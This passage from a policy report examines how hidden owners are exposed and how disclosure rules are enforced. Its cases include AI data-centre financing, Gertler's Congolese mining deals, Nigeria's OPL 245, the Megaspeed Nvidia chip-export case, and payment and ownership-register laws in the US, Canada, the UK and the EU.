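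AI Now reports less progress by states. It urges them to ban the non-disclosure agreements, but the state bills it cites concern other kinds of disclosure. A 2025 Virginia bill would have created a public website on data centres, and a California bill would require monthly reports of energy and water use. Residents would not learn from either bill who had the right to use the computing. *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (2026), by the American consumer group Public Citizen, also calls on states to stop companies from abusing non-disclosure agreements.

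### Names without clauses

The AI Now Institute wants developers to name every company involved in a project, including shell companies, operators, financiers and users, and to update the list each year. It would also ban the use of special-purpose vehicles to stay anonymous. Its *Require Full-Deal Transparency* calls on federal policymakers either to stop listed companies from using such vehicles to keep data-centre investments off their balance sheets or to fully investigate the terms.

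A list of names would have helped in Mooresville, but it would add less at Hyperion because Meta and Blue Owl announced their partnership themselves. The list would show both companies but not the four-year exit, the guarantee or the limits on Blue Owl's use of the campus. Meta's filings already summarise the exit and the guarantee, so the arrangement is less hidden than the phrase "off-balance-sheet" suggests.

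Meta explains most of its other deals in far less detail. Hyperion has its own passage in the accounts because Meta owns part of the venture. In the same report, Meta reports a total of about $183 billion for leases that had not yet started, covering data centres, rented space in other companies' facilities and network equipment. It says these leases run from just over one year to 30 years, but does not name the sites or landlords. A privately held AI developer that rents a cluster does not have to publish even a total.

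## Investigated cases of hidden owners

Meta and Blue Owl announced their partnership themselves, but other owners try hard to stay hidden. When journalists, prosecutors or campaigners expose one, their accounts document a method of concealment and the record that revealed it. These cases can't establish how common the method is, because nobody can count the owners who are still hidden.

The exposed cases are probably not typical either. Reporters go after large sums and well-known names, and feuding business partners sue each other, which brings private papers into open court. An owner with modest dealings and contented partners may never be identified. Even so, we can use each case as a rough test of the disclosure rules. If investigators needed years and a leak to learn something that a published contract would have contained, the rule requiring contracts to be published could have saved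 those years.

### Dan Gertler's mining deals

Dan Gertler, an Israeli businessman, began trading diamonds in the DRC in the late 1990s and became a close friend of Joseph Kabila, the country's president from 2001 to 2019. Companies linked to Gertler later bought stakes in copper and cobalt mines from the state, often from its mining company, Gécamines. Many of these companies were registered in the British Virgin Islands, where the public could not look up their shareholders.

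In 2013 the Africa Progress Panel, chaired by former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan, examined five such deals from 2010 to 2012. The state had sold the assets for $275 million, about a sixth of their estimated market value of $1.63 billion. The difference was nearly twice the DRC's yearly budget for health and education. Gertler has always denied getting the assets improperly. Valuations of undeveloped mines are uncertain, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain by valuation error alone.

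In one of the five deals, the same stake changed hands twice in 2010. Gécamines and ENRC, a mining group then listed in London, each owned half of a copper and cobalt venture called SMKK. Gécamines sold its half for $15 million to Emerald Star, a British Virgin Islands company linked to Gertler. ENRC then paid a total of $75 million for it. If Gécamines had sold directly to ENRC for $75 million, the state would have received five times as much.

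By the time of the panel's report, Gertler's link to these companies was fairly well known. It was harder to find out whether anyone else had a share. Global Witness suspected that Congolese officials might be among the beneficiaries. Gertler denied it, and no public record confirmed the suspicion or ruled it out.

Later evidence came from a court case and a leak. In 2016 Och-Ziff, an American hedge fund that had financed some of Gertler's business, agreed to pay about $412 million to settle charges of bribery in several African countries. The court documents described an Israeli businessman, identified only as "DRC Partner", who had paid Congolese officials more than $100 million in bribes. News organisations identified the partner as Gertler, who denies wrongdoing and was not a defendant. In November 2017 journalists published the Paradise Papers, which included files from the offshore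 law firm Appleby. The files revealed that Glencore, a Swiss mining and trading company, had lent $45 million to a Gertler company in 2009, when it wanted his help in negotiating with the Congolese authorities. Glencore said the loan was on commercial terms.

Six weeks after the leak, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Gertler and a group of his companies over what it called "opaque and corrupt mining and oil deals". It cited the estimate of $1.36 billion in lost revenue, so the case for sanctions rested partly on research that had been public for four years. In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration quietly gave Gertler a one-year licence to use the American financial system, and the Biden administration revoked it in March. In 2022 Gertler's group agreed to hand back mining and oil rights that the Congolese government valued at about $2 billion.

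Under the current EITI Standard, Emerald Star would have had to declare its beneficial owner. An honest declaration would have confirmed Gertler's role in early 2010 and should also have listed any official with a stake, however small. But an official using a nominee to hide a stake would have been very unlikely to disclose it.

A published sale contract would have been more useful because it would have shown the $15 million price before ENRC completed its purchase. ENRC's shareholders could then have asked why their company was about to pay five times as much. The International Monetary Fund halted its lending programme in the DRC at the end of 2012 because the government had not published the full details of another Gécamines sale to a British Virgin Islands company.

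A payment report would have shown $15 million from Emerald Star but not who owned the company. Payment data could have revealed more about a later arrangement. Global Witness reported in 2017 that Glencore's Congolese subsidiary had paid a Gertler company more than $75 million in royalties and fees originally due to Gécamines. Anyone comparing the mine's contract with Gécamines' receipts would have found money missing and had reason to ask where it went.

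### The oil minister behind OPL 245

OPL 245 is a deep-water oil block off Nigeria. In April 1998 Dan Etete, the oil minister under the military dictator Sani Abacha, awarded it to Malabu Oil and Gas, a company formed only days earlier. Malabu was supposed to pay a $20 million fee but paid only about $2 million. Its founding papers listed three shareholders, including Abacha's son under a shortened name, but did not name Etete.

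A later government cancelled the award and gave the block to Shell, then returned it to Malabu in a 2006 settlement. In 2011 Shell and the Italian oil company Eni paid the Nigerian government about $1.3 billion for the licence. The government kept about $208 million as a signing fee and passed the remaining $1.1 billion to Malabu.

Etete's stake came to light through a lawsuit over an unpaid fee. Emeka Obi, a middleman, had helped arrange the sale, and his company sued Malabu in London for payment. Etete told the High Court that he was only a consultant to Malabu. In July 2013 the judge, Elizabeth Gloster, found that he had held a substantial beneficial interest in the company since its formation 15 years earlier. She relied on emails and testimony that no registry would contain. Negotiators for the oil companies had met Etete during the talks, so the buyers had known far more than the Nigerian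 public about who they were dealing with.

Prosecutors in Milan charged Eni, Shell and 13 people, including Etete and Eni's chief executive, with international corruption. They argued that much of the $1.1 billion was meant for bribes to Nigerian politicians and officials. The court acquitted all the defendants in March 2021, and the acquittals became final in 2022 when the prosecution dropped its appeal. A judge had convicted Obi and another middleman in a separate trial, but an appeal court cleared them both.

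The acquittals are consistent with the London judgment because Gloster had to decide who was behind Malabu, and the Milan court whether prosecutors had proved a corrupt agreement. A company can have a hidden owner without its customers having committed a crime. Citing OPL 245 as a proven case of bribery by Shell and Eni goes further than the courts did.

A register that relied on Malabu's own declarations would probably have missed Etete, since the company had already filed a list of shareholders that left him out. Even that list became unreliable, and Abacha's son later complained that someone had removed his shares from the company's records without his consent. Checks on applicants might have raised doubts about a company that was a few days old and couldn't pay the fee, but Etete, the hidden owner, was the official in charge of the award.

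The other two rules would have been more useful in 2011. The published agreements would have shown that the government was passing most of the money to Malabu. Payment reports from both sides would have shown this too, because $1.3 billion left the companies and only $208 million stayed in the treasury. Either could have led reporters to Malabu quickly, but neither rule required the documents to name Etete.

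### Three owners in one year

A more recent case, in computing, resembles these. Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. It began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) dates Megaspeed's incorporation to 2015, under the name 7Road International.

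Its registered owner changed twice in 2023, as Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, found in Singapore's company records:

| Period | Registered owner |
|---|---|
| Until March 2023 | 7Road |
| March to November 2023 | Huang Le Limited |
| Since November 2023 | Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed that year |

Huang Le Limited shares its name with Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's managing director during the same eight months.

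The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that Megaspeed's chip purchases after its separation from 7Road would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary. According to Thairath Online, a Thai news site, the split came five months after the United States introduced its chip controls. The timing suggests that the split may have been meant to avoid the controls, but 7Road, a gaming company, might also have sold its foreign arm for ordinary business reasons.

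7Road's shareholders include the Chinese central government and several local governments, according to the *Times*. Before joining Megaspeed, Alice Huang had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road. In *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) also used corporate records to connect Megaspeed with past Chinese state investment. These links show Megaspeed's origins but don't establish that the Chinese state, or anyone at 7Road, kept a stake after 2023.

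On paper, Megaspeed's present owner is easy to find. One registry search shows that Swiftdata holds all 10 million of its shares, and a second leads to a person, Tan Yong Pong, who is the sole director of both companies. According to the *Times*, a Singaporean named James Tan, apparently Tan Yong Pong, owns Swiftdata.

Reporters had less success when they tried to meet the owner. In 2025 the *Times* found an accounting firm at the holding company's address, and the staff didn't know how to reach Tan. A human resources manager at Megaspeed said that Tan was never in the office and that most of the directors lived in China. Swiftdata changed its address in April 2026. When Liang visited the new one that November, an interior design firm had been working there for more than four years, and its co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata. But the two companies shared a company secretary, so the address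 may simply have come from that person's files.

An absent owner with a borrowed address may be a nominee, but these facts don't prove it. Singapore also requires companies to report the people who control them to a central register, which only public agencies can search. The police may therefore have a name that reporters don't, though it would be only as reliable as Megaspeed's declaration.

### Chips imported and chips in use

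Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025. The *Times* put their value at nearly $2 billion, using records from ImportGenius, a trade data company. Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware across Megaspeed's affiliates up to November 2025. Bloomberg's total may be higher because it covers more than one subsidiary and a longer period.

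The $4.6 billion bought about 136,000 chips, according to Thairath Online, or roughly $34,000 per chip including the servers. More than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell series, which the United States barred from export to China.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade through public records, uses the same total in a report published that September, but it credits the figure to news reports and so does not confirm it independently. It dates the imports from 2022 to 2025, a period that begins before Megaspeed existed under that name. C4ADS adds that a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" behind the company "may have ties" to China. This is a cautious conclusion for a group that specialises in tracing ownership, which suggests that the corporate records did not establish who the owners were.

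The same report suggests that little smuggling appears in documents. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or 0.3% of the value of Megaspeed's imports. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly.

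Suspicion about Megaspeed's own chips began in September 2024, when an official from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, inspected its Malaysian data centre and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Three people familiar with the visit told the *Times* that this worried officials because unused machines are easy to move elsewhere. The officials suspected that some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

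Later reporting found that Megaspeed had imported many more chips than usage data could account for. Crypto News Navigator, a news aggregator that relayed the findings, also describes a presentation that Megaspeed gave investors in 2024. On one slide, Megaspeed said the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner was "in a specific area", without naming the place. Investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding that was advertising jobs near a Shanghai site, working on restricted Nvidia chips.

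Together, these findings are a good reason to investigate, but each has an innocent explanation. Chips still in boxes don't show up as used, and neither do chips in a data centre that nobody has connected with the company. The slide could have been a salesman's exaggeration. Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that there was no clear evidence of violations.

A physical count would be much stronger evidence. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm compared serial numbers in the racks with those on the import records, its check would be similar to an EITI accountant's check of royalties. But Megaspeed is paying for the count, so outsiders would want to see the list of chips.

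### Alibaba as customer and creditor

Megaspeed's human resources manager told the *Times* that most of its clients were Chinese. Thairath Online names Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, as a main customer. American rules allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips outside China, so renting them was not in itself a violation. As a customer, Alibaba may have decided what ran on many of the machines without owning any part of Megaspeed.

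Alibaba also has a claim on the equipment. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) found that Speedmatrix had pledged computing equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, which could claim them if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. Speedmatrix signed the agreement on 18 June 2024, nine days before a $25.4 million shipment of servers with Nvidia chips. Malaysian records showed the pledge still in force in November 2026.

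The pledge helps explain where Megaspeed got its money, which the *Times* had been unable to establish. Megaspeed's accounts show that total assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, while liabilities rose from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion. Nearly all the growth therefore came from creditors, and very little from its shareholder. Whoever supplied those billions may have had more influence over the company than Tan did.

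Culper Research, an American investment firm, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba had channelled billions of dollars to Megaspeed through Apex. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to gain if investors believed the allegation. The Malaysian record is better evidence, but it confirms only that Apex had security over the equipment. It doesn't show how much money changed hands, or whether Apex lent the money or paid it in advance for computing.

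The document that revealed this connection had been in Malaysian corporate records for almost two years before Culper drew attention to the link. It is closer to a published contract than to a share register, and no share register would have shown the connection.

### What Nvidia checked

Nvidia told the *Times* in October 2025 that its compliance staff had looked into Megaspeed and concluded that it was "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China" and had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia said its employees had visited Megaspeed's sites several times, most recently that week, and had found a small commercial cloud business and no evidence of diversion.

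The ownership finding matches the public records, which show that Swiftdata is a Singapore company with a Singaporean owner. Nvidia's answer may have been accurate but still missed the risk, because a check on shareholders would not reveal a Chinese creditor, a Chinese main customer or directors who lived in China. Aaron Bartnick, a former technology-security official in the Biden administration, told the *Times* that Megaspeed's ownership claims were among "many red flags" that should have made Nvidia's executives hesitate.

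By then Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The US Commerce and Justice departments disclosed in November 2026 that they had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the following month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). When the *Times* asked in October 2025 why Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, Nvidia offered no explanation. In its statement, Nvidia said that inspectors had found nothing wrong but did not mention that it had ended sales four months earlier.

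Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told American lawmakers in December 2026 that the company had still found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia's chips, and he promised to find out whether it had. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a news digest produced with AI tools, reports the testimony.

### From suspicion to an indictment

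American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In October 2025, days after the *Times* published its findings, Senator Cotton's office (2025) released a letter asking the Commerce Department to look into the company's "suspicious ownership". The same month, Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating suspected breaches of local law.

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Apex, to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on this list. According to *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Singaporean and American investigations were both still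 open the next day.

American prosecutors went further on 8 December, when the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman. The other two defendants, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, were charged in March. Both worked for an American server manufacturer that Liaw had co-founded. Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to send servers with Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed and its customers, some of them with ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed is not a defendant. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives, so no court has tested the allegations.

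The indictment's most important allegation about ownership, as *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports, is that Shao financed purchases for Megaspeed and used companies he controlled to hide whom the orders were for. Inquisitr adds that the server manufacturer had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in early 2025, and that Liaw allegedly texted a broker that Megaspeed was the real buyer behind another company's order. The broker pleaded guilty in October.

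If that is true, the manufacturer's check worked for the visible customer but failed to detect the hidden one. As with Malabu, the name of the person or company missing from the paperwork appeared in private messages, which no register or contract archive would hold.

The indictment also refers several times to an unnamed "Owner-1", whose description appears to match Alice Huang, according to the Associated Press as relayed by Inquisitr. The indictment does not name Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing. The label does not fit the public records, which show that Swiftdata has held every Megaspeed share since November 2023. Prosecutors may be referring to an earlier stake, or they may believe that someone other than the registered shareholder owned the company. The identity of Megaspeed's beneficial owner therefore remains uncertain.

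Two other allegations concern influence more than ownership. According to Reporter World's *Nvidia chip network* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article links a Chinese national facing fraud charges in Singapore to the network of companies around Megaspeed. Gooding's *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* says the *Times* reported on the day of the indictment that Megaspeed executives had kept in contact with China's main spy agency. Such contact would matter to a government trying to establish who directs the company, but it would not make the agency an owner.

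### Two buyers in California

The Megaspeed affair led reporters to look at Nvidia's other customers. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two American companies with Chinese owners. The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing (AIAIAI.FYI, *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips*, 2026).

RiCloud AI runs data centres from San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong, according to *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the findings. RiCloud became an official Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation, and Nvidia counts sales to it as US sales in its filings. CBS also found that RiCloud had agreed to lease 300 servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. Such an unusual customer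 is a reason to ask who will really use the servers, but many companies have moved into AI from other businesses.

Aivres, the second company, sells servers and is in the top tier of Nvidia's partner programme. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reports that it changed its name from Inspur, which is also its Chinese parent's name, after the United States blacklisted the parent in March 2023. The blacklisting did not cover Aivres, so it could keep buying from Nvidia. Faisal cites trade records showing that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, of which about $3 billion involved computers with Blackwell chips.

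Some of those exports went to Megaspeed. In 2025, a year before the CBS investigation, the *Times* reported that Aivres supplied most of the advanced chips that Speedmatrix imported. The newspaper also identified Aivres as Inspur's subsidiary, with the help of WireScreen, a company that compiles Chinese corporate records. Aivres's old name had been a fairly obvious clue to the link.

Neither owner was well hidden. Yuxing is a listed company, and CBS worked mainly from corporate filings and court records that others could also have read. The owners were easy to overlook because the buyers had California addresses and their sales counted as American. A seller that asked each customer for its ultimate parent, and checked the answer, should have found both.

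### Who found the owners, and how long it took

The cases from mining and oil differ from the computing cases in both the records that investigators used and the time they needed:

| Connection | Who exposed it | Main records | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gertler's companies and the Gécamines sales | Campaigners and the Africa Progress Panel | Company documents and sale terms | Up to three years |
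| Glencore's loan to Gertler's company | Journalists | Leaked law-firm files | Eight years |
| Etete and Malabu | A London judge | Emails and testimony in a dispute over a fee | 15 years |
| Swiftdata and Megaspeed | *The New York Times* | Company registry and visits | Just under two years |
| Apex's claim on Speedmatrix's equipment | Culper Research, then Cheong and Liang | Malaysian corporate records | Almost two years |
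| Yuxing and RiCloud AI | CBS News | Corporate filings | About 14 months |
| Inspur and Aivres | *The New York Times*, then CBS News | Trade and corporate records | About two and a half years after the parent's blacklisting |

The times run from the deal or change of ownership to the first detailed account listed here, so some would be shorter if earlier, little-noticed reports exist.

The computing cases look quicker partly because the discoveries were easier. In each case, reporters linked one company to another, and registries and trade databases are good for finding such links. The slowest discovery in the table was the only one that proved a person's secret stake despite that person's denial, and it took a lawsuit. Nobody has yet proved such a stake in a computing company. If the dispute over Megaspeed's ownership goes to court, the evidence may resemble the emails in the Malabu case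 more than an extract from Singapore's registry.

Timing also distorts the comparison. Companies have had a strong reason to hide who is buying AI chips only since 2022, when the United States restricted exports of them. If a buyer hidden since 2022 took 15 years to be exposed, as Etete did, the case would not appear in a list of computing cases until 2037.

Outsiders made most of these discoveries, even though insiders often had better information. Shell and Eni had met Etete, and Nvidia's staff had been inside Megaspeed's data centres. Buyers and sellers trying to complete a deal have less reason than reporters to keep asking questions. American investigators were looking into Megaspeed a year before the *Times* published its article, but they said little publicly until November 2026. Other suppliers that wanted to check the company in the meantime had to rely on the press.

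## How the rules were enforced and how they were weakened

The American charges in the Megaspeed case concern the export of servers, and nobody is charged with misreporting who owned a company. Penalties for breaking a disclosure rule are rare in oil, gas and mining too. Sometimes the regulator has no power to punish, as with the EITI and private companies. Sometimes it has the power but hardly uses it, which seems to be true of the payment laws. A court or government can also remove the rule, as the US Treasury did in 2025 when it exempted nearly every company from its ownership register. Neither heavier fines nor more staff would solve all three problems, because fines have no effect if nobody imposes them and a regulator can't enforce a rule that has been removed.

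| Rule | Heaviest penalties | Known use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EITI Standard | Suspension or removal of a country | Repeated | In force |
| Section 1504, United States | Action by the SEC, with limited liability for false statements | No well-known case | In force, in a weaker form |
| ESTMA, Canada | C$250,000 per offence, with each day a separate offence | No well-known case | In force |
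| Payment regulations, UK | Fines, and up to two years in prison for false statements | No well-known case | In force |
| Ownership register, UK | Up to two years in prison, or a civil penalty of up to £10,000 | Few prosecutions, many warning letters | In force, with new identity checks |
| Ownership registers, EU | Each country sets its own | Varies by country | No general right of public access |
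| Corporate Transparency Act, United States | $500 a day before adjustment for inflation, and up to two years in prison | No well-known case | American companies exempt |

A lack of penalties doesn't prove that companies ignore a law. Large listed companies usually file their reports regardless of the likely fine, as the hundreds of reports in Rauter's study suggest. Penalties matter more for owners who gain a lot from secrecy, but the payment laws rarely cover such owners.

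### Countries that the EITI suspended

The EITI can punish a country only by changing its membership status. The board can suspend a country for a very low Validation score, a missed deadline or the mistreatment of civil society groups. Angola's 63.5 out of 100 was not low enough to cost it its membership. The following cases suggest when suspension changes what a government does:

| Country | What the EITI did | What happened next |
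|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | Removed it in 2010 after it missed the deadline for its assessment | It was still outside a decade later |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Suspended it in 2013 over incomplete and unreliable figures | It published a fuller report and passed in 2014 |
| Gabon | Removed it in 2013 after a missed deadline | It rejoined in 2021 |
| Azerbaijan | Suspended it in March 2017 over restrictions on civil society | It left the next day |
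| Niger | Suspended it in October 2017, partly over civil society | It left the next month and rejoined in 2020 |

The DRC is the best example of a suspension that worked. The board had objected to specific gaps in a report, and the government and companies could fill them within about a year. But the suspension didn't reveal who ultimately owned the offshore companies that had bought the country's mines, because the EITI did not yet require members to disclose owners.

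Azerbaijan had more to lose politically by complying. The EITI had already downgraded it in 2015 and asked it to let campaign groups register and receive foreign grants more easily. The government simplified some of the procedures but kept the main restrictions. Leaving the EITI in 2017 didn't cut Azerbaijan off from international finance. Later that year, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved a $500 million loan for a pipeline to carry Azerbaijani gas west.

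Gabon returned while it was seeking support from the International Monetary Fund, so the Fund may have had more influence than the suspension. No study has compared suspended countries with similar ones that kept their membership. Judging from these few cases, suspension seems able to make a government that wants to remain a member produce a missing document, but it is much less likely to make a government tolerate its critics.

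The United States, a candidate since 2014, withdrew as an implementing country in November 2017, without having been suspended and before its first Validation. It said that the EITI's requirements did not fit American law. Companies there could choose whether to disclose their income-tax payments, and many, including ExxonMobil and Chevron, had not done so. Because the EITI is voluntary, it could not compel the United States to stay. The United States continued to support the EITI as a donor, helping to pay for implementation in other countries.

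The EITI's power over companies is weaker still. It publishes assessments of the companies that support it. In its 2026 assessment of ExxonMobil, for example, it checked whether the company publishes a list of the subsidiaries it controls, which ExxonMobil does. If ExxonMobil stopped, the EITI could criticise it or end its status as a supporter, but the EITI can't withdraw that status from a company that has never supported it.

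### Fourteen years to the first American reports

Section 1504, the American law campaigners had wanted, took 14 years to produce its first reports. Congress passed it in 2010 and gave the SEC 270 days to write the detailed rule. The SEC adopted one in 2012, and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, challenged it in court.

In July 2013 a federal judge, John Bates, struck the rule down on two grounds. The SEC had read the law as requiring it to publish every company's full report, when the law might have allowed it to collect the reports and publish only a summary. It had also not justified refusing to exempt payments in countries that ban disclosure. One of these was Angola, where the campaign for disclosure began and where oil companies needed formal permission from the petroleum ministry to reveal anything. An exemption could therefore have removed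 Angola from the reports.

Oxfam America sued the SEC over the delay that followed, and in 2016 the SEC adopted a second rule, which required figures for each contract and dealt with secrecy laws by letting companies apply for exemptions case by case. The rule lasted less than a year. *Congressional resolution aims to eliminate rule on extractive transparency* (Saldinger, 2017) reported that Congress began to cancel it in January 2017 through an expedited procedure. This procedure, under the Congressional Review Act, lets a simple majority in each chamber overturn a recent regulation. President Trump signed the resolution that February.

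The administration argued that the rule imposed costs without quantifiable benefits and that American companies would lose business to foreign competitors that didn't have to report. Rauter later found that companies required to report did lose ground to those that weren't, which gives the second argument some support. But by 2017 European and Canadian companies were already reporting, so American companies would have been at a disadvantage mainly against state-owned and unlisted competitors.

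ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, covered the dispute in its investigation of Western oil companies in Kazakhstan. It quotes Jana Morgan, a former director of the American branch of Publish What You Pay, as saying the industry "fought tooth and nail" to dilute the rule. Morgan opposed the industry in the dispute, but the lawsuit alone shows that it was willing to resist hard.

After the vote, Section 1504 still required the SEC to issue a rule, but the Congressional Review Act barred it from reissuing the cancelled one in substantially the same form. The third rule therefore had to be different, and the SEC changed it mostly by requiring less disclosure. The SEC adopted it in December 2020 by three votes to two, according to *Big US oil companies reveal massive payments to foreign governments* (2024), a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post.

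Besides defining a project more broadly, the rule exempts many smaller companies, as well as payments that foreign law forbids companies to disclose. Companies can also wait a year before reporting payments for exploration. *First Resource Extraction Payment Disclosures Due by September 26, 2024* (2024), a guide by the law firm Covington, explains that companies "furnish" these reports to the SEC instead of "filing" them. Investors can sue more easily over a false statement in a filed document, though general laws against securities fraud still apply to furnished reports.

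Late reports also have few consequences. A listed company that misses the deadline for its annual accounts can lose the right to use a short form when it sells new shares, which slows fundraising. Filing a payment report late does not have this effect, according to Mondaq's *Down to the Wire*.

The first reports arrived in September 2024. McLaughlin (2024) calculated for Reuters that ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips had paid more than $42 billion to foreign governments in 2023, about eight times what they paid in the United States. ConocoPhillips paid $6.5 billion worldwide, of which $1.3 billion went to the United States. Americans could now ask more precisely than a year earlier whether their country charges too little. The ratio doesn't prove that it does, because companies produce different amounts in each country under different tax systems.

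The reports may be more useful in countries that publish nothing themselves. *Lifting the Veil on Tens of Billions in Oil Company Payments*, by Inside Climate News, begins with a campaigner from EG Justice, a group that works on corruption in Equatorial Guinea. The EITI removed that country in 2010, so its citizens lost reporting they might have used. American companies' duty to report doesn't depend on whether the country's government wants to be transparent.

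### Section 1504 in 2026

The rule is still in force. Tucker and Holmes's *Reminder for Resource Extraction Issuers* (2025) gave 29 September as the deadline for the second year's reports. The third set was due on 28 September 2026 under the timetable in Gibson Dunn's *Reminder for Resource Extraction Issuers* (2024), because the usual date fell on a Sunday.

The future of Section 1504 is less secure. In July 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published a discussion draft that would repeal it. That would go further than the 2017 resolution, which cancelled one regulation but left the SEC obliged to write another. The draft had no named sponsor or bill number, and Congress has not passed it. A committee has sent a January 2026 bill, *H. R. 7085* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), to the full House, but that bill would repeal a different duty, which requires companies to report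 on minerals that may finance armed groups in and around the DRC.

Repeal in one country can weaken support for the rules elsewhere. The European, Canadian and American laws are each easier to defend while the others exist, because a government can tell its companies that their main competitors have to report too. If the United States dropped its rule, European companies would have a better case for repealing the European ones.

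### Fines that hardly anyone has paid

Under Canada's ESTMA, a company that fails to report can be fined C$250,000, and each day counts as a separate offence, so a report 30 days late could in theory lead to fines of C$7.5 million. But Natural Resources Canada, the department in charge, has mostly relied on guidance, reviews and letters to companies, and no fine under the law has become well known.

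In Britain, directors commit an offence if their company fails to deliver its payment report, and anyone who knowingly makes a false statement can go to prison for up to two years. The FCA can separately fine listed companies that break its own version of the rule. No prominent case has resulted from these powers either.

A regulator may have good reasons not to prosecute. If a company files late because it has misunderstood the rule, a letter is cheaper than a prosecution and gets the report published sooner. Checking whether a report is accurate is much harder, because the regulator would need the company's contracts and payment records, and perhaps the foreign government's accounts.

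The British ownership register had a more basic weakness. For most of its history, Companies House had to accept almost any filing in the correct form. It gained the power to question and reject suspicious information only in March 2024. In May 2024 it also gained the power to impose civil penalties of up to £10,000 without going to court.

The first person convicted of giving the register false information was Kevin Brewer, a businessman who had been trying to show how easy it was. In 2013 he registered a company in the name of Vince Cable, the minister then responsible for Companies House, and told Cable about it. He later did the same with other politicians' names. In 2018 a court ordered him to pay about £12,000 in fines and costs. The authorities could identify him mainly because he had told them what he had done. The far larger number of people who gave false details and kept quiet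 were harder to find.

Companies House has sent nearly one million letters over the identity checks, but they are only warnings. If even 5% of them led to the maximum civil penalty, the fines would total almost £500 million, so Companies House will presumably have to choose which cases to pursue.

The register of overseas property owners has a better sanction. A foreign company that has not registered generally can't sell its British property, mortgage it or grant a long lease, because the Land Registry will not record the transaction. Enforcing this doesn't require anyone to find the owner or collect a fine. But a company can ignore the duty while it only holds the property, which may be why thousands of properties still seemed to have unregistered owners in 2023. The sanction also does not penalise a company whose entry is complete but false.

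### The European ruling on public registers

European law made ownership registers public in 2018, and the European Union's highest court ended that four years later. A 2015 directive had limited access to authorities, banks and people with a "legitimate interest". The 2018 amendment let any member of the public see each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the nature and extent of their stake.

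Two challenges came from Luxembourg. In one, the owner of a property company, whom the court called WM, had asked the register to hide the entry because publicity could expose the family to fraud, kidnapping or blackmail, and the register refused. On 22 November 2022, in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*, the Court of Justice held that general public access was invalid.

The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify a serious interference with privacy and that public access might help, but it did not accept that such access was strictly necessary. Anyone in the world could use the data to piece together a person's wealth and investments. Once someone had downloaded the data, that person could no longer control who kept it or passed it on. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was too hard to define, but the court replied that this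 difficulty did not justify giving everyone access. It also saw transparency as a duty of public institutions, which could not by itself justify publishing details about private people.

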